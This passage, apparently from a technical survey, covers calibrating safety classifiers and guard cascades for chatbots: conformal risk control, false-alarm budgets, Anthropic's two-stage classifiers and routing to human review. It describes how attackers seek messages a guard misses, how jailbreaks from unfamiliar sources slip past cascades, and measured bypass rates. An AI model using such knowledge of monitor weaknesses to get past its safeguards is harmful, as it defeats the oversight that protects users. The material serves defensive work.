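| Exact versions of the guard and, for a probe, the main model | Tracing a change to its cause |
| The policy wording and prompt format | Repeating the measurement under the same conditions |
| The old guard, or a probe's weights, layer and scaling values | Comparing versions and going back if necessary |

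The number of harmless texts depends on the target. To measure a false-alarm rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$ about 95% of the time, Berlin gives the rule

$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}.$$

Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 harmless texts, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. A thousand texts are enough to notice a rise from 1% to 15%, but not to distinguish 1% from 1.5%. Stored texts also become less representative as traffic changes, so the deployer should add fresh samples over time. (The next section explains what guarantees fresh samples can give.)

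If privacy rules prevent a deployer from keeping users' messages, the deployer can still use public or synthetic prompts to detect a large change between model versions. However, a threshold set on those prompts may give a different false-alarm rate on the deployer's own traffic.

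## Statistical guarantees for a threshold

A threshold that flags exactly 1% of a sample of harmless messages will flag a somewhat different share of the next day's harmless traffic because the sample was finite. Statistical methods can account for this and keep the true error rate below a chosen limit for any classifier, even one with badly calibrated scores. These methods assume that new messages resemble the labelled ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to send messages that don't.

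### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a simple rule. The operator needs $n$ labelled items that nobody used to train or tune the guard. Each item also needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. For missed harm, the loss is 1 if the guard misses a harmful message and 0 if it catches it. Lowering the threshold can turn a miss into a catch, but never the reverse. The operator picks the highest threshold $t$ at which

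$$\frac{L_1(t) + \dots + L_n(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $L_i(t)$ is the loss on item $i$ and $\alpha$ is the limit.

Suppose an operator has 200 harmful messages and wants to miss at most 5% of harmful traffic. The number of misses plus one, divided by 201, must not exceed 0.05, so the guard may miss at most 9 of the 200. The threshold is therefore the tenth-lowest score.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 200 messages and the next harmful one is equally likely. Random draws from a single source satisfy this. In a ranking of all 201 messages by score, the new one is equally likely to land in any position. The guard misses it only if it scores below the tenth-lowest of the other 200 and is therefore among the ten lowest of the 201. The chance of that is at most 10/201, or 4.98%.

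The same reasoning covers losses between 0 and 1. If a threshold kept the average loss over all $n+1$ items below the limit, the expected loss on the new item would also be below it, since the new item is equally likely to be any of them. The operator can't see the new item's loss, so the rule adds 1, the largest possible loss, to the total for the other $n$ items. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

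The added 1 also determines the smallest usable sample. Even with no misses, $1/(n+1)$ must not exceed the limit, so a 5% limit requires at least 19 harmful examples and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at the lowest score among 100 known harmful records and describes this as a zero-miss guarantee on the observed data. For new records from the same source, the average miss rate under this rule is at most 1/101, or about 1%.

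The rule doesn't work for measures that can both rise and fall as the threshold moves, such as F1 or the share of flags that are correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in such cases the rule can leave the expected loss arbitrarily close to its maximum.

### Three promises that sound alike

"At most 5% harm gets through" can mean that missed harmful messages make up at most 5% of all traffic, or that at most 5% of harmful messages are missed. A limit on false alarms is a third guarantee. Each of the three needs different calibration data.

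| Limit on | Calibration data | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm passed, as a share of all traffic | A random, labelled sample of all traffic | More harm, or new kinds of harm |
| Misses, as a share of harmful messages | Harmful messages representative of those in the traffic | New kinds of harm |
| False alarms, as a share of harmless messages | Harmless messages representative of those in the traffic | New kinds of harmless text |

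A limit on missed harmful messages as a share of all traffic can be nearly worthless when harm is rare. If 7% of messages are harmful, as in ToxicChat, a 5% limit allows the guard to miss 71% of the harmful ones. If 1% are harmful, an operator could meet the limit without a guard.

A limit on misses sets a maximum threshold, and a limit on false alarms sets a minimum. If the guard ranks messages too poorly, the maximum is below the minimum and no single threshold meets both limits. (An operator can then pass the cases in between to another classifier or a person, as the next section describes.)

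Any of these limits can also hide failures in a small group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that call software tools, where an acceptable average can hide errors in a rare but dangerous field such as a payment account. It sets a separate threshold and risk limit for each kind of field. The same approach would work for harm categories, but each category would need enough examples. Inan and colleagues kept roughly 22 self-harm prompts for evaluation, which is too few to certify a miss rate below 4.3%, even if the guard caught all of them.

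### Control on average and with stated confidence

The 5% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With a set of 200 messages, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold will usually be between about 2.4% and 8.4%, and it exceeds 5% for about 45% of such sets. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (2025) shows the same effect in an experiment where the average guarantee held but 20.92% of individual trials exceeded the target.

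An operator who draws a fresh sample every week might accept this, because the good and bad draws average out. An operator who keeps one threshold for a year would probably want more assurance. They can compute an upper confidence bound on the miss rate at each threshold, which is the highest true miss rate still plausible given the sample, and use the highest threshold whose bound is within the limit. At 95% confidence and a 5% limit, that threshold can miss at most 4 of 200 harmful examples in the sample, instead of 9.

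When a guard misses none of $n$ harmful examples, the 95% upper bound $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which makes it roughly $3/n$. These are the smallest samples that can certify each limit, all with no errors observed:

| Limit | On average | With 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, found no false alarms in three categories with 115 to 118 harmless English cases each, but could not rule out a true rate as high as 3.2%.

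If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, people would have to label about three million random messages to collect 3,000 harmful ones. Searching only the messages that the guard has already flagged would be faster, but that sample would contain none of the guard's misses, so almost any guard would pass certification.

Operators sometimes have to choose among options that don't form a single scale from lenient to strict, such as pairs of thresholds or different prompts. Learn-then-Test, a method from 2021, tests, for each option, the hypothesis that its true error rate exceeds the limit, and accepts the option only if that hypothesis is rejected. The method corrects for the number of options tested, most simply by dividing the permitted chance of a mistake by that number. With 20 options, certifying a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence then takes 5,989 harmful examples with no misses, instead of the 2,995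 needed for one option.

### What poor scores cost

Like a plain false-alarm budget, these methods use only the order of the scores, so bad calibration by itself does not hurt their performance. If the classifier ranks prompts badly, a limit on misses leads to over-blocking, and a limit on false alarms leads to missed harm. Classifier B in the first section, which gave every prompt the same score, could meet a 5% limit on misses only by flagging every prompt.

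Tied scores are a form of bad ranking. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limited false alarms to 1% in a test of detecting phishing and spam emails. They calibrated the rule on 2,000 legitimate emails, so it flags a new email only if at most 19 of those score as high or higher. They compared this rule with an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | False alarms, conformal | Recall, conformal |
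|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, average of three answers | 105 | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

GPT-4o loses the most recall because lowering its threshold to the next score it uses would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1.5%. Averaging three answers creates intermediate scores and recovers some of the loss. Breaking ties at random raised recall to 80.0% but made 17.2% of decisions depend on chance, so the system could block an email on one run and clear it on another.

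The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the conformal rule. The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a 4% false-alarm rate would have meant about 68 false alarms, but the target allowed only 17. Anyone who counted them would have rejected Claude's ordinary threshold. The ordinary method seems to have handled ties carelessly, and simply counting false alarms might have led to the same threshold as the conformal rule.

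### Monitoring a reply as it unfolds

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied both kinds of control to monitors that check a chatbot's output step by step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below the threshold. As with Anthropic's output classifier, the operator calibrates the threshold on whole conversations, so it needs no correction for repeated checks.

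The tests of false-alarm limits used two sources of harmful content. The first was a set of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, scored by Llama Guard after each turn. The second was FineHarm, a set of single replies, scored by a small model trained to detect harm token by token. The false-alarm rate stayed controlled on both, but the share of harmful items caught was close to 100% on FineHarm and stayed below 80% on the conversations scored by Llama Guard.

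An experiment on mathematical answers shows how much a weak score can reduce detection. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong answers when it used a model trained to check reasoning steps, but only about half when it used the chatbot's own token probabilities.

The simple thresholds did about as well as a more elaborate sequential test and raised alarms earlier. The average rule caught more than the confidence bound did, as expected given its looser guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues also derived limits on misses but tested them only on mathematics, so their results don't show how much over-blocking such a limit would cause in content moderation.

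### Certifying a prompt

Some general-purpose models return only a verdict, which leaves no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) adjusts the instructions instead. Its simpler method generates 20 candidate prompts and uses Learn-then-Test to find those whose miss rate is below a limit with 90% confidence. It then picks the one that lets through the most harmless messages. A second method uses the test results to write better prompts, but restricts how much the search can learn from the calibration data so that the guarantee still holds.

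The simpler method certified a prompt in 8 of 12 prompt-injection settings, and the adaptive method did so in all 12. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on test data. When the researchers repeated the adaptive method on 50 random splits with a 20% limit on the miss rate, it certified a prompt in 49, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit. Their miss rate averaged 9%, so the method was much more conservative than the guarantee required.

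This caution is partly due to small samples. One dataset had 149 attacks for calibration. To certify a miss rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, a prompt tested alone could miss at most nine of them. Correcting for 20 candidate prompts lowered that maximum to five for each prompt.

Stricter limits on missed attacks also led to more harmless documents being blocked. With GPT-4o mini as the judge on documents with hidden instructions, the adaptive method's prompt for a 10% limit missed 2% of attacks but blocked 42% of harmless documents, even though 10% is a loose limit for serious harm. Its prompt for a 20% limit missed 11% of attacks and blocked 14% of harmless documents.

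*C-SafeGen* (2026) extends conformal guarantees to the whole process of writing a guarded reply. Its method can bound the risk for given settings or find settings that meet a chosen bound.

### CORA and the meaning of its limit

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to AI agents that operate a phone. One model scores the risk of each proposed action, such as a tap or a text entry, and the system carries out the action if the score is low enough. Otherwise, a second model recommends aborting, asking the user or reconsidering. In a test on 1,075 held-out actions with a 5% risk limit, the system carried out 90% of the actions. Harmful actions that it carried out made up 2.42% of all 1,075.

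The paper says that a limit of 1% ensures that on average no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The actual guarantee is weaker, because the formula divides the number of harmful actions carried out by the number of all actions proposed, including those not carried out. If the system carried out only a tenth of the proposed actions, half of those could be harmful without exceeding a 5% limit. On the harmful tasks in the paper's own benchmark, harmful actions carried out made up 4.37% of all steps but 5.34% of the steps carried out.

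*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) addresses the stronger guarantee, a limit on the share of errors among the outputs that a system lets through. This share can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter, so the simple rule doesn't cover it. The paper instead uses confidence bounds to test thresholds, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first that fails.

CORA's guarantee also covers only the first model's decision. A separate experiment included the second model and kept the same threshold. The system carried out 93.3% of actions, and the harm rate was 5.67%, above the limit. If both experiments used the same 1,075 actions, the second model released about 36 actions that the first had stopped, and about 35 of them were harmful. A system that includes a way to overrule a certified threshold has to be calibrated as a whole.

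### Attackers and exchangeability

The main objection to these guarantees is that attackers look for messages that the guard misses, rather than drawing them at random from last month's traffic. Once they find one, they can send it repeatedly. We can then infer little about the next harmful message from the 200 harmful examples. Jailbreaks and unfamiliar text can also shift scores a lot, as earlier sections described.

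Bista and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate when some messages differ from the calibration data, and the same reasoning applies to misses. If a share $\varepsilon$ of harmful messages is of a new kind and the rest still resemble the calibration data, the average miss rate is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the original limit. With a 5% limit and 20% new attacks, the miss rate could reach 25%. If most harmful messages use a new jailbreak, the bound exceeds 50% and is too loose to be useful.

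Limits on false alarms are much less exposed to attack, since harmless users aren't trying to get past the classifier. Attackers could still push false alarms above the limit by slipping their own texts into the calibration data, and ordinary changes in traffic can have the same effect. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on one source of legitimate email and tested it on another, false alarms rose to 2.1%, about twice the limit.

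**Weighting the examples.** If the operator knows how the mix of messages has changed, they can give more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues replace the rule with

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(t) + w_{\text{new}}}{\sum_i w_i + w_{\text{new}}} \le \alpha,$$

where $w$ is how much more common that kind of message is now than in the calibration data. Suppose 20 of 200 harmful examples are jailbreaks, but jailbreaks now make up half of harmful traffic. Each jailbreak gets a weight of 5 and each plain request 0.56. For a new jailbreak and a 5% limit, the guard may miss one jailbreak in the calibration set or nine plain requests, but not both.

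This assumes that the weights are right and that today's jailbreaks resemble the 20 in the sample. Weighting can't correct for kinds of attack missing from the sample. CORA includes a version that weights actions by how often each phone app appears, but Feng and colleagues don't claim that it restores the exact guarantee.

Another version replaces each example's loss with the largest loss over a specified set of changes to that example. An operator could rewrite each of the 200 harmful requests in 50 ways, keep the lowest score for each request and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of those scores. The limit then holds against an attacker who picks the best of the 50 rewrites, provided the underlying requests are still exchangeable. It doesn't cover any other rewrites. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result but don't test it on a safety classifier.

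In a related test that carries no guarantee, Jawad and colleagues let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. A prompt certified at a 10% limit let through at most 7%, or two of the 30, while an ordinary optimised prompt let through 80%. But the certified prompt was probably the one that blocked 42% of harmless documents, so much of its robustness may come from over-blocking.

**Adjusting the threshold online.** Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, drop exchangeability entirely. After each decision, their method updates the threshold by

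$$t_{\text{next}} = t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{loss}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, a miss lowers the threshold by about 0.01 and every other message raises it by 0.00001. The long-run average loss then approaches the limit or stays below it for any sequence of messages, including one chosen by an attacker. The method needs a safe setting to fall back on, which for a guard could be flagging everything.

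The guarantee is weak over short periods. With these values and a starting threshold of 0.5, it allows up to 61 misses in the first 10,000 messages, whereas a miss rate of 0.1% would mean 10. The threshold also rises slowly during quiet periods, so an attacker who waits is more likely to get through. Because the loss here counts misses among all messages, the threshold could keep rising until nothing is flagged if the share of messages that are harmful is below the limit.

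A more basic problem is that the method requires the operator to learn whether each decision was right. A robot can soon detect whether it came too close to a pedestrian, but a moderation team never hears about most of the harmful messages that get through. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method on robot navigation, a simulated factory and stock trading, not on content moderation.

**Watching for new attacks.** An operator can also look for signs that the assumption has failed. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use the chatbot's internal activations to compare a stream of attack prompts with each known attack method. Their main detector raises an alarm after three consecutive checks in which no single known method explains the last ten prompts. It detected 45.8% of unseen attack sources, and a version that uses the stream's whole history detected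 64.8%. With either detector added, an existing jailbreak defence escalated another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded.

Both detectors rely on consecutive attack prompts usually coming from the same source. In a product with thousands of simultaneous users, attacks from different sources would be mixed, and the ten-prompt detector can raise a false alarm when its window contains prompts from two known attack methods. After an alarm, the operator still has to collect and label examples of the new attack and then set a new threshold to restore the guarantee.

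## Passing uncertain cases to a larger classifier or a human reviewer

If no single threshold keeps both misses and false alarms within their limits, an operator can pass on the uncertain cases. In a cascade, a small classifier scores every case and a larger one scores only those the first passes on. The last stage can also be a human reviewer.

### Two ways to choose the cases

A middle-band cascade applies the two thresholds described in the first section to the smaller classifier's score. It allows messages below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to the larger classifier. GuardChain, the system that Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, uses thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65. *Beyond Linear Probes* applies the same idea within one classifier, which computes a simple probe's score first, stops if that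 score is close enough to 0 or 1, and otherwise adds terms for interactions between neurons.

A flag-and-escalate cascade has one low threshold at the first stage. The system allows everything that scores below it and sends everything else to the larger classifier, which decides whether to block. The first classifier never blocks anything itself, so its false alarms use computing time but don't affect users. Its threshold can therefore be much lower than if it worked alone.

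Neither design corrects a confident miss that scores below the lowest threshold. If a harmful message scores 0.02, GuardChain's band lets it through without sending it to the larger classifier. A flag-and-escalate cascade would escalate the same message at a threshold of 0.01 but not at 0.05. Even 0.01 can be too high, since the missed attacks in Biswas' tests of injection detectors had average scores between 0.001 and 0.007.

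The designs differ in how they handle confident false alarms. If a harmless message scores 0.97, the middle-band cascade blocks it immediately, while the flag-and-escalate cascade sends it for a second review.

### What a cascade costs

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the larger one and $e$ the share of messages escalated. The average cost per message is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2,$$

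or $c_1/c_2 + e$ as a fraction of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything. If the cheap classifier costs a third as much as the larger one and escalates 10% of messages, the fraction is 0.43. Escalating nothing would still leave it at 0.33.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, the study that recalibrated 18 guardrails, built a middle-band cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guardrail and an 8-billion-parameter one. The cascade's accuracy was within one percentage point of the larger guardrail's, at 55% lower cost. If cost is proportional to size, this saving implies that the small guardrail escalated about 20% of the inputs. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so the cascade could still have missed more unsafe inputs than the larger guardrail.

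### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's successor to its first Constitutional Classifiers uses a flag-and-escalate cascade, in which a small classifier passes the exchanges it flags to a larger one (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The team began with a single classifier that scores the chatbot's reply together with the user's prompt. This classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of input and output classifiers, so the team put a model about a third of its size in front of an updated version.

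They set the two thresholds on different kinds of data. The second-stage threshold is set so that the classifier, used alone, flags 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The first-stage threshold is low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal adversarial testing. The second stage therefore limits false alarms, and the first stage has to let through as little harmful content as possible. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

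This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier. The newer second-stage model alone would have cut compute to a third, so cascading roughly halved it again. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, matching the formula (0.33 out of 0.43). Escalating fewer conversations would therefore have saved little, but a more efficient first stage could save a lot.

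In the next version, a linear probe replaced the first-stage model. The probe uses activations that the chatbot computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. The paper estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

If the probe's score exceeds its threshold, the second-stage classifier scores the conversation too, and the system combines their logits:

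$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined logit is −0.7, which gives a harm score of 0.33. The classifier's logit can outweigh the probe's, but only if it is far enough in the opposite direction. Combining the two reduced misses in Anthropic's tests, probably because their scores were less alike than those of two separate classifiers.

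Anthropic ran this version on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives a compute fraction of 0.055, about an eighth of the previous 0.43. The paper reports that compute fell eightfold relative to the first cascade and 40-fold relative to the single classifier.

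| System | Computing cost (earlier generation = 100) | Refusal rate on live traffic | Serious bypasses per 100,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Single classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers. A comparison with the paper's own rebuilt version of that system, which had a 0.073% refusal rate, seems fairer, and by that measure the improvement is modest. The cascade without a probe refused slightly less often than the cascade with one, although the two guarded different Claude models.

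The figures for serious bypasses are based on very few cases. The last figure comes from a single success in about 198,000 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as 2.8 per 100,000. The large cost reduction is well established, but the gain in robustness over the first cascade is not.

### When the larger model is no better

A middle-band cascade passes on the cases that are hard for the cheap classifier, but they may be just as hard for the larger one. The extra call then wastes money and can replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

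Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, measured how much perfect routing between a smaller and a larger classifier could improve results. On WildGuardMix, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 67.0% with 1 billion parameters and 70.5% with 8 billion. An ideal router, which would use the larger version only where the smaller one is wrong and the larger one is right, would reach 81.0% while sending on just 5.1% of the items. It would beat the larger version alone because the smaller one gets some items right that the larger one gets wrong.

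The correct labels aren't available when a router is in use, so SafeRoute predicts which cases need the larger guard. Lee and colleagues ran both guards on labelled examples and marked each case where only the larger one was right. They then trained a small network to recognise these cases from the smaller guard's internal state.

The SafeRoute paper compares SafeRoute with a rule that escalates when the smaller guard's entropy is above 0.5 bits, which happens when its harm score is between 0.11 and 0.89. Averaged over six datasets, the F1 for picking the right cases to escalate was 49.6% for SafeRoute and 34.7% for the entropy rule. The entropy rule did better on OpenAI's moderation dataset, at 41.7% against 35.0%.

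Temperature scaling lowered the entropy rule's F1 to 16.6%. Lee and colleagues kept the 0.5-bit limit after rescaling, so many easy items probably moved into the band. The drop isn't evidence against calibration, because temperature scaling doesn't change the order of items by uncertainty. With a limit adjusted to the new scale, the rule would have chosen the same items as before.

### Predicting the value of a call

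Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, predict how much an expert call would help. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, they define the value of calling the larger model as

$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y \mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y \mid x).$$

If the probe assigns the correct label a probability of 0.30 and the expert assigns it 0.90, the value of calling the expert is 0.60. If the probe assigns it 0.95 and the expert 0.05, the value is −0.90, and the system should keep the probe's score.

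Computing the value requires the correct label, so Pona and colleagues compute the value on labelled examples and train a second probe to predict it from the same activations. The system calls the expert whenever the predicted value exceeds a threshold.

Learn-then-Test, the method from the previous section, sets that threshold. The operator names a budget, such as 35% of inputs, and the method finds thresholds that stay within it with 90% confidence. Before testing, it discards any threshold that calls the expert more often than another without performing better on a separate sample, so the system can use less than its full budget. In 500 random splits with a 30% budget, the system exceeded the budget in 3% of splits with a strong expert and 4% with a weak one. The guarantee limits the number of expert calls but not the number of misses, and it assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration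 data.

The tests involved detecting high-stakes conversations, such as some medical ones, rather than harmful text. The probe read the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the strong expert was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The baseline sent the most uncertain inputs in each batch of 128 to the expert. With a 35% budget, predicting the value of calling the expert raised AUROC by 4.0 points and accuracy by 2.8 points over this baseline.

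The weak expert was worse than the probe on average. With this expert, the gains were 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy. The system called the expert on only about 35% of inputs, even when the budget allowed 80%.

Two examples show how escalating cases by uncertainty can go wrong. In one, the probe correctly gave an MRI report a low score of 0.051, but the baseline sent the report to the expert, which wrongly scored it near 1. In the other, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the probe confidently labelled the conversation low-stakes. The baseline ranked it 100th of 128 for uncertainty and did not escalate it, whereas the value probe sent it to the expert, which scored it correctly. A learned rule can therefore catch some confident misses that would never be escalated if only mid-range scores were.

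The MRI example is weaker evidence against an ordinary middle band, because the baseline measures uncertainty by how close a score is to the median score rather than to 0.5. A band from 0.35 to 0.65 would not have escalated a case that scored 0.051.

The value probe was also trained on labelled examples from the same four datasets used in the test, whereas the safety probe was trained on synthetic conversations. Some of the gain may come from that extra data. The value probe's predictions were only moderately good, with a rank correlation of 0.33 with the true value for the strong expert.

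Pona and colleagues also tried a yes-or-no target like SafeRoute's. With the strong expert, AUROC was at most 1.2 points lower than with the continuous value, and accuracy was about the same. With the weak expert and a 50% budget, the yes-or-no target lowered AUROC by 2.6 points and accuracy by 3.8. The simpler target therefore seems adequate when the expert is clearly better than the first stage.

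An operator can instead require a minimum accuracy and minimise expert calls. With a target of 80% accuracy at 90% confidence, the system fell short of the accuracy target in 5.6% of 500 trials, compared with 43.6% when the threshold only had to meet the target on the calibration data. The stricter method found no acceptable threshold in about a third of the trials, and when it did find one, it escalated 45% of inputs, compared with 21% for the simpler method.

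### Escalation on unfamiliar inputs

GuardChain shows that a middle band can perform badly when the traffic changes. Its three stages are a filter for suspicious phrases, a LightGBM classifier that uses word frequencies, and a language model with 130 million parameters. Majhi and colleagues first tested it on jailbreaks from the same sources as the training data, then on jailbreaks from five sources held out of LightGBM's training.

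| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 96.8% | 41.2% |
| Phrase filter and LightGBM | 90.9% | 43.5% |
| All three stages | 91.1% | 57.3% |
| Last stage alone | 96.0% | 98.1% |

On new sources, most attacks scored so low that they never reached the last stage. The paper counts 2,307 of 3,196 attacks (72.2%) as confident misses of this kind, but that number appears to include every attack that the first two stages missed, since the last stage then caught 397 of them. About 60% of the attacks still got through the full cascade.

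Because 97% of the test prompts were attacks, flagging every prompt would have given an F1 score of 98.5%, slightly higher than the 98.1% the last stage achieved alone. The last stage's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. Sending every prompt to it would have prevented most of the misses but caused many false alarms.

Widening the band of scores treated as uncertain from 0.45–0.55 to 0.35–0.65 raised F1 on new sources from 47.8% to 57.3%, but changed F1 on familiar sources by at most 0.2 points. An operator who tuned the band only on familiar traffic would have had no reason to choose the wider one.

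The phrase filter seems to have caused a separate problem. On familiar sources, adding it to LightGBM lowered F1 by 5.9 points, and the full cascade did worse than either of its main classifiers alone. Only 1.9% of prompts reached the last stage, so that stage could correct few earlier errors.

The savings on new sources were also smaller than reported. Majhi and colleagues estimate a cost of \$3.58 per million requests, compared with \$6.80 for running the last stage on everything. They count only the last stage's cost for each escalated prompt, although LightGBM had scored it too. With both stages counted, the cost formula gives $2.77 + 0.203 \times 6.80$, or about \$4.15.

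A falling escalation rate can be a warning sign of lower accuracy. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) studied image-classification cascades in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*. On one dataset, as image quality gradually declined, accuracy fell from 92% to 80–85%. The share of images passed to the larger model should have risen, but it fell from 50.5% to 34–39%.

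In other tests, Mitra and colleagues distinguish two reasons for failure. Sometimes the larger model was still accurate but the smaller one no longer sent it the right images, and sometimes both models failed. Sending a wider band of scores to the larger model helps only if that model is still accurate. The tests used small image models, so the numbers are weak evidence about guard models, but an operator can make the same distinction by having people label a random sample of messages that the smaller classifier cleared and comparing those labels with the larger classifier's verdicts.

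Learned routers can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested routers that choose which of several chatbots should answer a request. When they split harmful requests randomly into training and test data, the router led to less harm than the best single chatbot chosen with hindsight, but it never did when they held whole harm categories out of training.

Operators don't have hindsight, so it is fairer to compare the router with the chatbot that looked safest on the training data. Against that chatbot, the router's median advantage on new categories was zero, although on average it reduced the rate of harmful answers by 0.7 percentage points with two chatbots to choose from and by 3.1 points with 44. In 82% to 91% of the combinations tested, the router sent every request to that same chatbot. The best cascade that an operator could have chosen without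 the test labels was also a single cheap model.

Choosing a chatbot is a different problem from choosing when to call a second guard, so this evidence is indirect. SafeRoute's advantage did carry over to some datasets it wasn't trained on, including ToxicChat, where its routing F1 was 56.8% versus 40.0% for the entropy rule. But a new dataset may not contain new kinds of harm, so anyone evaluating a router for guards should also hold out whole harm categories. They should also compare the router with the single guard they would have picked from the training data.

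### Choosing what people review

Human review is usually the slowest and most expensive stage. A larger classifier can check a message while the user waits, but a reviewer often can't, so the operator has to decide whether to hold or release the message in the meantime.

Hu used the Safety-Flag benchmark to test how well a model's confidence identifies its mistakes. For each general-purpose model, Hu set aside the least confident half of the decisions for review and measured the error rate on the other half. Gains ranged from 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points. These are four of the six models:

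| Model | ECE | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the unreviewed half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.6% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.8% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.7% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.7% | 32.1% | 24.7% |

Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo have almost the same expected calibration error (ECE), but review helps Qwen far more. Qwen was wrong on about 23% of the items in its less confident half, five times the rate in its more confident half. OLMo was wrong on about 40% of its less confident half, only 1.6 times the rate in its more confident half. Even if the less confident half went to review, a quarter of OLMo's automatic decisions would still be wrong. Mistral has a much higher ECE than OLMo and gained the most from review.

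ECE is a poor guide here because a team with a fixed capacity only needs to rank decisions by confidence. If reviewers can handle 500 items a day, they take the 500 least confident decisions, and temperature scaling would not change which 500 those are. Classifier B in the first section had an ECE of zero, but its scores would not help reviewers choose which decisions to check.

### Learning to predict errors

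Low confidence is only one sign that a verdict may be wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a simple model to predict whether an LLM moderator's verdict is right. Its inputs are the moderator's token probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers the moderator can give instead of "yes" or "no". One means that the evidence is inconclusive, and the other that the policy doesn't settle the case. An operator could send cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and cases the policy doesn't settle to whoever writes the policy.

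On OpenAI's moderation dataset, this predictor separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than token probabilities alone for all seven models tested. For GPT-4o mini, the AUROC rose from 83.6% to 93.5%. On short videos in 12 languages, it did better for only three of nine models. The video test contained 45 errors per model, so small differences are weak evidence.

The predictor needs labelled verdicts for training, about 3,500 for the text dataset. Bachar and colleagues also had the moderator reason before answering, but this inflated its confidence and worsened its calibration, as reasoning did for the guards discussed in earlier sections.

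If reviewers are always right, review pays when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of a review:

$$1 - c > \frac{c_{\text{review}}}{c_{\text{error}}},$$

where $c$ is the probability that the automatic verdict is correct. Bachar and colleagues set the ratio on the right at about 0.64, based on reviewers' pay and the estimated loss of customers. At that ratio, an operator should send a verdict to review only if it has at least a 64% chance of being wrong. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, a 1% chance is enough.

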